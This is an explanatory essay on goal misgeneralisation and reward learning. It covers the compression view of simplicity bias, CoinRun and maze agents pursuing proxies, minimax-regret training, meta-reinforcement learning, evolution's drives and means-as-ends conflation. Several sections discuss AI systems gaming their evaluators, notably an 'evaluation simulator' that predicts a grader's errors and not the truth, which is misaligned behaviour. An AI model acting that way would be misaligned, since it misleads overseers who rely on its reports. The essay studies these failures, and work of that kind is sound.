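People often expect training to find the simplest rule that fits, and this expectation can support opposite predictions about whether a system will pursue the metric. "Get a high score" is a short rule that covers every training situation, but a system may need a lot of machinery before it can represent a score at all.

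Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea of simplicity into a calculation. Suppose someone wants to record the labels of N training examples in as few bits as possible. They can first write down a rule, at a cost of L bits, and then correct its errors, at an average extra cost of D bits per example. The total is

L + N × D.

Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per example. The accurate rule starts 900 bits longer but wastes 0.25 fewer bits per example, so the totals are equal after 3,600 examples. With fewer examples, the shortcut gives the shorter record.

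Researchers tested whether networks switch rules at the points the theory predicts. The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Each image also had a small pattern at its right-hand edge, which the researchers could make highly predictive, but using it required the network to memorise many variants. Across these experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. The theory also considers only rules that use entirely separate features.

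If two rules fit the training data equally well, D is the same for both, so the rule with the lower L wins regardless of N. In the maze, more examples with cheese in the corner would never move the learner from one tied goal to another. L depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues estimate it from how much error a network makes while learning a rule, so a "simple" rule is in practice one that this network learns quickly. Paren lists many rival definitions of simplicity, including low frequency, few parameters and a boundary with few straight pieces, and there is no consensus on which is right.

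The argument that a system will learn to pursue the metric is strongest when training is varied. Suppose each kind of task has its own proxy, which takes 50 bits to learn, while a general ability to work out what will score well takes 5,000 bits. The proxies then take fewer bits in total until there are 100 kinds of task, after which the metric takes fewer. If the system already has the general ability for other reasons, learning to pursue the metric may take fewer additional bits even with only a few kinds of task. Marty and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining, which can make a complex rule easier to learn by teaching a network some of the rule's components in advance.

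By the same reasoning, the maze mouse is more likely to learn a proxy. Nothing in the picture it receives as input represents reward, so to pursue reward itself it would have to build the concept from scratch, and doing so would bring no more reward in training than heading for the corner. DragonGod makes a similar argument about humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at while evolution was shaping them.

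Other theoretical work simply assumes that proxies are easier to learn. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which studies language models trained on the outcomes of their reasoning, defines a feature's difficulty as the number of examples needed to learn it, and assumes that shortcuts need far fewer than genuine reasoning does. Its justification is that shortcuts often rely on local cues while reasoning takes several steps. That is plausible for many tasks, but it leaves open whether the metric itself would be hard to learn for a system that already understands what scoring is.

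Even in varied training, a preference for simple goals doesn't favor the metric over all other goals. "Do what the designer wants" may be just as general, and so is "calculate digits of pi" in a system that believes high scores will help it do that. A rule that is short to state can also be slow to apply, and pursuing a score directly is usually slow.

The results on digits also give reason to doubt that more data will lead a learner to the intended goal. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more they used the digit's shape, which was the intended feature. But where the edge patterns predicted better than shape, still more data led the networks to switch from shape to those patterns. Something similar could happen with a grader, an automated process that scores a model's answers. If the grader slightly favours long answers, "satisfy the grader" predicts the score better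 than "answer well", and enough training might make the difference worth learning. Marty and colleagues studied only image classifiers, so the comparison with graders is an analogy.

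## Training that separates the metric from its proxies

Adding more mazes with cheese in the corner would give the mouse no reason to prefer cheese to corners. Adding a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere might. Mazes of the second kind are *distinguishing cases*, training situations in which pursuing the metric and pursuing a given proxy lead to different scores.

### What it costs to follow a proxy

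Suppose a fraction α of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and a mouse that goes to the corner anyway loses Δ in each of them. It loses nothing in the other mazes, so its average loss is αΔ. With a maximum score of 1, α = 1% and Δ = 1, the average loss is 1% of the maximum. This breaks the tie, since the best policy now goes to the cheese, but training still has to respond to a very small difference.

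The two-cue mouse shows how slow the response can be. Let S be the sum of its two weights and D the cheese weight minus the corner weight. If the two cues are equally strong, the mouse finds the cheese with probability σ(S) in ordinary mazes and σ(D) in distinguishing mazes. The average update changes S by 2(1 − α)σ(S)(1 − σ(S)) and D by 2ασ(D)(1 − σ(D)).

These formulas are the same apart from the factors 1 − α and α. With α at 1%, the mouse therefore learns to choose the cheese over the corner 99 times as slowly as it learns the ordinary mazes. It needs about 7 episodes to get the ordinary mazes right 90% of the time, and about 660 to do as well in mazes where the cues conflict. If the designers stopped after 100 episodes, the mouse would succeed in over 99% of the ordinary mazes but only 62% of the conflicting ones. Its average score would be 0.99, so it would look almost fully trained.

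### Losses that disappear in the noise

These figures come from average updates, which leave out luck. Population geneticists have studied the effect of luck for a long time. Some carriers of a gene variant leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to the variant, so its frequency wanders, a process called *genetic drift*. In a standard model with N individuals and one copy of the gene in each, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. If it gives its carriers a small advantage s, the chance is approximately

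(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In a population of 1,000, a variant with no advantage takes over 0.1% of the time. A variant with a 1% advantage takes over about 2% of the time, but one with a 0.01% advantage does so only 0.11% of the time, barely more than with no advantage. As a rule of thumb, selection has little effect on advantages much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size. The advantage itself is the same in a small population, but luck averages out only in a larger one.

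Suppose a breeder has one mouse that seeks cheese and another that seeks the corner, and wants to keep the one with the higher average score. The true difference is 0.01, but each mouse sometimes gets lost, so its score varies from maze to maze with a standard deviation of 0.3. The breeder would have to test each mouse in about 7,200 mazes before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If only one maze in a thousand distinguished the two mice, each would need 720,000 mazes, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the fraction of mazes that distinguish them.

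A policy gradient is more efficient than this breeder because it credits the reward in each maze to the actions taken there. But its updates are still noisy, and the ordinary mazes keep changing the same parameters. So there is no fixed value of α below which training fails to respond to the reward lost by following a proxy. The threshold depends on the noise, the length of training and how strongly the learner initially favours the proxy.

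### Moving the coin

Langosco's group saw an agent run past the coin in *CoinRun*, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen, not to test their goals. The coin's fixed position didn't matter for its original purpose.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of just 2% made the agents much better at getting the coin when it could be anywhere, and larger shares helped more.

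Measuring this is hard because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would miss an invisible one. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a crude program that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

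The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to pursue coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the corner of the maze where the cheese could appear, their agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

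Moving the coin doesn't show whether an agent that ignores it is trying to go right or trying to reach the wall at the end, because both goals produce the same behavior while the wall is solid. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, their agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its predictions. So the part that predicts reward and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies.

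### Choosing mazes by regret

If cases that distinguish the metric from its proxies are rare, designers could train on them more often, but first they have to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to find them without knowing the proxy in advance.

The paper calls each maze a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true score by more than C. A fraction α of the training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing fraction rises to β.

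Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that ordinary training finds some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. The first theorem shows that if α is no greater than ε, at least one policy that training could accept pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true score there by more than βC. The proof applies the αΔ calculation to a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α is 1%, ε is 2%, β is 90% and C is 0.8, training could accept a policy that loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but its likelihood depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

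The proposed remedy uses regret, measured here as a shortfall in score and not as a fraction of the best possible score. If V(π, θ) is the average score of policy π in level θ, its regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

with the maximum taken over all policies π′. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and a lot when it isn't. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest in its worst level. We can picture an adversary that always gives the mouse the maze where its regret is highest. It no longer matters how rare that maze was in the original training distribution.

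According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best on this criterion also scores within ε of the best in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every one and have no regret anywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mix. (If the policy can't see everything, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is weaker.)

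Training on the levels where the mouse scores worst works badly, because the worst scores come from mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and no mouse can learn anything from those. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels that the adversary stored with this approach were unsolvable under most training mixes, and the resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret, because the best possible score there is also zero, so selecting for high regret avoids such mazes.

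### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

The researchers tested these ideas in three small grid worlds:

| Environment | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
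| Keys and chests | Collecting keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the last environment, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are far more keys than chests.

Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mix. When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of the mix than those listed in the table, it produced agents that did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

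The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. The more advanced one also edited copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall, but in the main experiments these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. When it had exact regret values, the editing method was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

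The shares in the table depend on how salient the dish is in the network's input. In the dish environment, the input repeated the dish's position six times to make the dish more salient than the cheese. When the input gave the position only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

Longer training also helped, but only up to a point. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish environment were distinguishing, ordinary training beyond 200 million steps gradually stopped producing agents that pursued the dish. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The two-cue mouse would eventually have stopped pursuing the proxy, which suggests this simple model leaves out something important about real networks.

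### Where the method failed

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score in a level. The exact values came from a program that solved each level, but such a program won't exist for most real tasks. The practical alternative was to use the highest score the agent had achieved in that level. This worked badly for keys and chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had so few chests that an agent rarely achieved a high score there by chance. The method therefore underestimated the best possible score and the regret, so it didn't give those levels enough priority.

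The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent, because they had few or none to store and repeat. Allowing edits that moved the cheese anywhere solved this, even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. So designers don't have to identify the proxy, but they do need some process that varies the features that separate it from the metric.

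The researchers also tested trained agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Several agents handled most positions but failed at a few. The theorem guarantees good behaviour from a policy that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret, but these training methods don't always find such a policy.

### When the goal itself varies

Designers can vary the goal as well as the mazes, and tell the system which goal applies. Suppose each maze comes with a card that names the cheese, a key or the corner, each a third of the time, and the mouse earns reward only for reaching what the card names. A mouse that always went to the corner would earn only a third of the available reward, a shortfall easily large enough for training to correct.

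Researchers call such systems *goal-conditioned*. A large example is AdA, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. It acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task's goal is a condition that the state of the world either satisfies or doesn't. AdA receives an encoded description of the goal and earns reward only while the condition holds. The task may hide some rules about what happens when objects meet, so AdA has to experiment. In training it gets up to six attempts at a task and remembers the earlier ones. One method of choosing its training tasks favoured those with high estimated regret.

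AdA's input also includes the reward from the previous step, which affects what a system can learn. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network that had to learn from its rewards alone which action was best. In each episode of the simplest task, the network chose between two levers 100 times. Each lever gave a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. These probabilities stayed fixed within an episode and changed at random between episodes. The network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull as input.

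After 20,000 episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights. It could still learn which lever was better in a new episode, because its internal activity carried information from one pull to the next. It outperformed two standard algorithms for this problem but did not match the optimal strategy. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. This approach is called *meta-reinforcement learning*, because one reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network that then carries out another. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a network trained this way approximates the best possible Bayesian strategy if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum.

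### Does reading the metric count as internalising it?

A system like this represents its recent reward and acts on it. It behaves as if it were pursuing reward, and does so in a much wider range of situations than the maze mouse. But a very simple rule can use reward in the same way, by pulling the same lever again after a 1 and switching after a 0. In Wang and colleagues' task, this rule would earn about 0.59 per pull in the long run, compared with 0.5 for ignoring the rewards and 0.67 for always knowing the better lever. The rule contains no estimate of future reward, and saying that it wants reward would be a stretch.

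If an experimenter froze the trained network's weights and sent a 1 to its reward input whenever it pulled the left lever, even if that lever paid nothing, the network would probably come to prefer the left lever. In this narrow sense it pursues the number at its input, which is closer to internalising the metric than anything the maze mouse does. This doesn't show that the network would look for other ways to raise that number, because it has only ever had two levers to choose from.

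AdA's reward always matches its stated goal, so its behaviour in training can't show which of the two it pursues. After training, an experimenter could test this by showing it one goal while rewarding another and seeing which it followed. Doing this during training would teach AdA to follow the reward whenever the two disagreed.

### What a grader cannot separate

The same problem affects any attempt to train a system to care about the cheese and not about reward. Suppose the designers add mazes that contain cheese but offer no reward for it. A mouse that seeks cheese gains nothing there, while one that seeks reward can look for it elsewhere. If they add mazes with reward but no cheese, the mouse that seeks reward does better again. Distinguishing cases can penalize a mouse for seeking the corner, but they can't penalize it for successfully seeking reward, because the score is the reward.

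The same difficulty arises in grading language models. Suppose a human engineer grades a model's judgements about whether code is correct. The designers want the model to say what it believes about the code, but it could instead learn to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a system that makes such predictions an *evaluation simulator* in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove two theorems about training on an evaluator's best guesses.

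In one theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that scores as well as possible in training is then an evaluation simulator. If the engineer wrongly approves 1% of the programs in a predictable way, the simulator scores 1 and an honest, accurate model scores 0.99. This is the αΔ calculation again, but now the honest model has the lower score. Here a training process too noisy to detect a loss of 0.01 would do less harm than a more precise one.

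Regret-based training could make this worse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward reliably favours the true goal in distinguishing levels, but acknowledges that this may fail in unusual cases. If the grader is wrong about some program, an honest model scores 0 on it and a simulator scores 1. The honest model's regret is therefore highest on the programs the grader gets wrong, and an adversary looking for high regret would choose those.

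The other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, perhaps on programs with subtle bugs. Honesty and simulation then earn the same training scores, so a training process that selects only on scores may produce either. The designers can't fix this by adding such programs to the training set unless they also find an evaluator that can mark them correctly.

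Friedl and colleagues prove only that training *may* produce the simulator in this second case. Their result also depends on the indifference assumption, but a real learner's inductive bias could favour either honesty or simulation. The theorem does not rule out training methods that examine how a network arrives at its answers, which could treat two systems differently even if they behaved identically throughout training.

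## Why evolution produced drives and not the pursuit of fitness

Animals seem to want food, sex, safety and company for their own sake rather than pursue inclusive genetic fitness, even though natural selection has been running for billions of years, in far more varied conditions than any set of mazes. This suggests that long and varied selection is not enough to make a system pursue the metric it is selected on.

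*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on LessWrong, describes hypothetical agents that care only about genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and they would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. If sweets began to harm their fitness, they would stop eating them. People aren't like this. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues only that people regularly trade off fitness against other values, such as when a couple stops at two children to get more sleep.

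### Executing adaptations

The usual formulation, that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness, comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors deal with some recurring problem. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that past selection built these mechanisms, and that present behaviour is whatever they produce under present conditions. An organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", whether or not the result is still useful.

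Tooby and Cosmides' best example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age. As adults, they showed little sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to an inherited mechanism for avoiding incest, which treats anyone a person lived closely with in early childhood as a relative. That cue was reliable among our ancestors, but in the kibbutz it caused the mechanism to rule out suitable partners.

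This follows the same pattern as the mouse and the corner. In the past, childhood companions and close relatives were nearly the same people, so selection favoured a mechanism that avoided close relatives as mates by avoiding childhood companions. In a new environment, the two groups no longer matched. Tooby and Cosmides have a counterpart to the training distribution, the *environment of evolutionary adaptedness*. It is a statistical summary, rather than a place or period, of the conditions that a species' ancestors met while an adaptation was evolving, weighted by how often each occurred and how much it affected fitness.

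A system can maximise something by executing instructions, as a chess program does with its estimate of the position. As with the mouse's heuristics, the test of whether a system is maximising something is whether its behaviour changes when that behaviour stops working. *Adaptation executors*, another LessWrong essay, applies this test to taste. If taste maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because human tastes evolved when calories were scarce.

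### Why not simply want fitness?

DragonGod's point that no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, since selection has built plenty of things that earlier animals lacked. Biologists have had the concept since the 1960s, and it doesn't seem to have changed what they want out of life. (This isn't quite a fair test, because their desires had mostly formed before they heard of it.)

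A second explanation is that feedback about fitness comes too late and too rarely to learn from. Suppose one diet gives each child a 50% chance of surviving and another gives it 60%. A parent who compared them by counting survivors would need about 200 children on each diet before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, credit the economist Arthur Robson with this small-sample argument. By contrast, an animal that enjoys certain nutrients gets feedback from every meal.

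Samuelson and Swinkels add that people cannot learn about some dangers from experience, because the first feedback they get is death. In their example, crossing a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise nothing happens. Eating a poisonous mushroom carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of death, and otherwise makes the person very ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but survivors learn to avoid the mushroom. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times gets no such warning and has a 63% chance of dying. This may be why many people fear snakes even when they know a particular snake is harmless, while few people fear mushrooms.

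The third explanation is that an inherited taste, like the pain of a stubbed toe, can reflect consequences that no individual could work out in one lifetime. On this account, an animal that understood fitness and tried to maximise it might still do worse than one with suitable cravings. Samuelson and Swinkels model this idea.

### The value of liking food

An animal comes across a meal. If it eats, it will survive to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. These vary from occasion to occasion, because getting at food can be dangerous and so can going hungry. The animal forms an estimate of each. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth an extra y in itself. It therefore eats when

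(estimate of p) + y > (estimate of q).

An animal with y = 0 cares only about the outcome. Selection favours whichever y leads to the most successes, and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best one satisfies

E[p − q | the animal's estimated difference is −y] = 0.

The condition concerns borderline cases, where an animal with drive y is undecided because it thinks eating is worse by exactly y. If eating were on average the better choice in these cases, a slightly stronger drive would lead animals to eat in some of them, and more animals would survive.

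In one example, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it accurately. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of q is an uninformative random number between 0 and 1. Ideally, the animal would eat whenever p is above 1/3. When its estimate of p exceeds its estimate of q by t, p exceeds q by 1/6 + t/2 on average. An animal with no drive eats only when t is above 0, but at t = 0 eating is still better by 1/6 on average, so it eats too seldom. The average advantage of eating falls to zero at t = −1/3, so the best drive is 1/3.

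Suppose eating has a 40% chance of success and the animal wrongly estimates that going hungry has a 60% chance. Without the drive it goes hungry. With the drive it eats, because the drive adds 0.33 to the 0.40 for eating, and the total is more than 0.60. The drive also causes mistakes. If eating has a 10% chance and the animal estimates 30% for going hungry, the drive makes it eat when it shouldn't. On average, an animal with no drive succeeds 50% of the time and one with the best drive succeeds 52.5% of the time, while perfect choices would give 55.6%. A drive of 1 makes the animal eat at every opportunity, which lowers its success rate to 50% again.

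So the animal that cares about something besides survival survives more often. But Samuelson and Swinkels also show that if the animal interpreted its information correctly, a utility function that counted only descendants would do better than one that also gave weight to food and sex.

In the model, selection can't correct the animal's beliefs instead, because the animal has to turn every signal into an estimate by the same rule, and no single rule suits all situations. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this as a simplified version of a real constraint. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps the animal reproduce. But giving a brain knowledge of vitamin A, and of all the ways it affects health and reproduction, would take an enormous number of coordinated changes.

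In this model, the strength of a drive reflects how badly the animal misjudges an action in borderline cases, so an important action may need no drive at all. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship. Where an individual's own judgement is nearly worthless, the best drive can be overwhelming, like the urge to blink, which people can resist for only a few seconds.

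The best drive can also depend on the situation. In another example, food within reach and food at the end of a hunt are equally valuable on average, but the value of the hunt varies more, so the animal's own judgment of it is more useful. The best push towards eating is therefore 3/8 for the food within reach and only 1/8 for the hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that temptation works like this, which is why a steak on the table is more tempting than the thought of one. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) gives a similar explanation of why people routinely expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get.

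These animals make one decision each and learn nothing, but a real animal learns throughout its life from its built-in likes and dislikes.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated this arrangement with two separate scores. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole lifetime, and the agent never sees it. A reward function r, which stands for the likes and dislikes an animal is born with, gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent learns from that. The *optimal reward function* is the r that produces the highest average fitness,

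r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where h is the history of one agent learning from r in a randomly drawn environment.

Their agents used *Q-learning*. For each state and action, the agent stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward just received plus its highest estimate for the new state.

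In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6×6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between lifetimes. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Water gave no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with 10% probability at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and thirsty. This one produced the highest fitness:

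| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent spends nearly all its time in the top row, where being thirsty lowers its reward by an extra 0.04. The fitness function doesn't penalize thirst, but every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one did, and a penalty of 0.04 was close to ideal. With much larger penalties, agents avoided thirst but didn't eat enough.

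Rewarding only eating should be enough in principle, since Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for any reward it is given. But this takes a long time because food and water are at least five moves apart, and credit for a meal moves back through the agent's estimates one step at a time before it reaches the decision to go and drink. A small penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately.

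The second experiment put food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did during that half could affect its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for opening a box than for doing anything else. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food appeared, they started eating at nearly their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn to get food from the boxes. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity.

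The candidates included purely fitness-based rewards, so the best reward function was guaranteed to score at least as high as those did. But it scored clearly higher, and it did so because it rewarded a means to fitness. Singh and colleagues chose which features a reward could depend on, however, and they found the best function by trying every combination, which evolution can't do. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, a later paper by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, treats the choice of an agent's reward as a design problem in its own right and argues that a limited agent can serve its designer better if its goals differ from the designer's.

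### When the means take over

Rewarding a means can also go badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this with a three-state example. Suppose a mouse lives in a nest, where its reward is 0. Each step it tries to leave, it has a probability ε of 1% of entering a cold tunnel, where the reward is −1. There it can stay as long as it likes or go on to some cheese, worth 20, after which it is back in the nest.

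The best policy is to keep going for the cheese. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst is to stay in the tunnel, which earns −1 per step.

The tunnel is unpleasant, but it is a good place to find oneself because cheese comes next. The *value* V of a state measures this by counting the rewards that will follow from it under the best policy, relative to the average. In this example, the tunnel's value is about 18.6 higher than the nest's. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value to degree β if it is equivalent to

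r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

If β is 7%, r̂ gives about 0.37 for each step in the tunnel and about 0.20 per step for continuing to fetch cheese, taking the nest as zero. A mouse that maximises r̂ therefore walks into the tunnel and stays there. It starts doing this at a β of about 6%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the mouse will end up in the tunnel if the cheese is valuable enough and the wait in the nest is long enough.

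They trace the failure to two properties of the environment. States with high reward are hard to revisit, and some states that are easy to revisit lead to high reward but are themselves much worse than average. They find the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent learned from a reward function that was itself learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Since the game ended once the level was complete, the agent stayed at the top of the ladder and collected its learned reward there indefinitely.

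Conflation can easily happen by accident. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position. A common method of learning rewards assumes that they are judging only what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also judge by future prospects, and each clip shows a single step, then with enough data the method learns V itself, up to a constant, which is complete conflation.

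### Which assumptions separate the two results

Singh's group found that agents do better when they value a means to an end, but Marklund's group found that valuing a means even slightly can be disastrous. Both are right about their own set-ups, partly because the learners are very different. Singh's agents begin knowing nothing and have a limited life in which to learn, so a hint about water helps them. Marklund's mouse has already found the best policy for its reward, so a hint can only distort its choice.

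The rewards also have different origins. Singh and colleagues scored each reward function by the fitness it led to, so they discarded any that trapped agents by the water. Nothing in Marklund's example checks r̂ against the true reward before the mouse acts on it. If someone ran a search like Singh's in the three-state world, a reward that led mice to live in the tunnel would score lowest.

But the search only fits agents' drives to environments like the ones it covered. Suppose Singh's agents moved to a world where they could eat while thirsty. Thirst would still lower their reward, so they would waste time on trips to the water until someone ran the search again. Much human behaviour that looks odd in terms of fitness seems to fit this description. Before contraception, people could not easily have a lot of sex without having children. Contraception let them repeat the means without reaching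 the end, much as the mouse can with the tunnel. So a drive can be the best available while selection is shaping it and a poor guide to fitness afterwards.

### Organisms that look like maximisers

Many biologists nevertheless treat organisms as maximisers of fitness, often successfully. Foraging animals, for example, leave a patch of food roughly when its yield drops to what they could expect elsewhere. Fromhage and Jennions (2018) defend applying inclusive fitness to whole organisms. The theory predicts that individuals will appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness when the effects of social interactions on fitness are additive.

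Tooby and Cosmides quote a bolder version from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species could come from animals applying one rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different circumstances. If so, the animal would have a goal similar to the metric it was selected on.

The avoidance of childhood companions as mates on the kibbutz is a problem for that version. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for a fitness benefit in this avoidance, and Tooby and Cosmides complain that one can always be found, such as that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive. They accept that treating animals as fitness maximisers is useful for building models, provided that nobody mistakes this for an account of how animals work. If behaviour matches what would maximise fitness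 today, some mechanism must be producing the match, and today's conditions must resemble the past in the relevant ways.

They also point out that an animal has no single fitness to maximise, because genes in the same body are inherited by different routes. Mitochondrial genes, for instance, pass only from mothers to their children, so sons do not spread them. What is best for one set of genes may not be best for another, so it is unclear what an animal that had internalised "its" metric would be trying to do.

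This is consistent with Fromhage and Jennions, whose claim is about what organisms appear to maximise. An animal can behave as if it were maximising fitness across all the conditions its ancestors faced without being motivated by fitness at all. Similarly, the maze mouse behaved in training as if it were maximising reward, though reward did not motivate it.

### Is evolution a good guide to trained networks?

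People who worry about advanced AI often cite human evolution as a case in which strong selection for a metric, fitness, did not produce minds that pursue it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates the claim that people don't maximise fitness from the more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. The second claim needs further argument because it depends on how similar AI training is to evolution.

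Turner and Pope think evolution and gradient descent are not similar enough. Evolution selected genomes, which specify a brain with some learning rules and built-in rewards. A person's adult values aren't in the genome but are acquired through years of experience. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a network's decisions. On this view, its counterpart in humans is the learning that happens within a lifetime, while evolution is more like an engineer's choice of architecture and reward function. If so, the fact that people don't pursue fitness is weak evidence about whether a network will pursue its reward.

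Singh's simulations partly support this. A search over reward functions plays the part of evolution. It never directly changes an agent's estimates of future reward, so fitness could affect those estimates only through the reward function. Although the agents are indifferent to fitness, they do in a narrow sense pursue the reward that trains them, because a Q-learner takes whichever action it predicts will bring the most reward.

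The strength of the objection depends on how much evolution specified directly. Turner assumes that people learn mostly from scratch. Tooby and Cosmides think that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms. In their account of the kibbutz, experience determines which people someone is sexually indifferent to, but the indifference itself is inherited. To the extent that they are right, evolution selected some human motives fairly directly, and those motives concern companions, snakes and sugar. Even then, a genome changes by random mutation and selection acts on it once per generation, so the inductive biases of evolution and gradient descent may have little in common.

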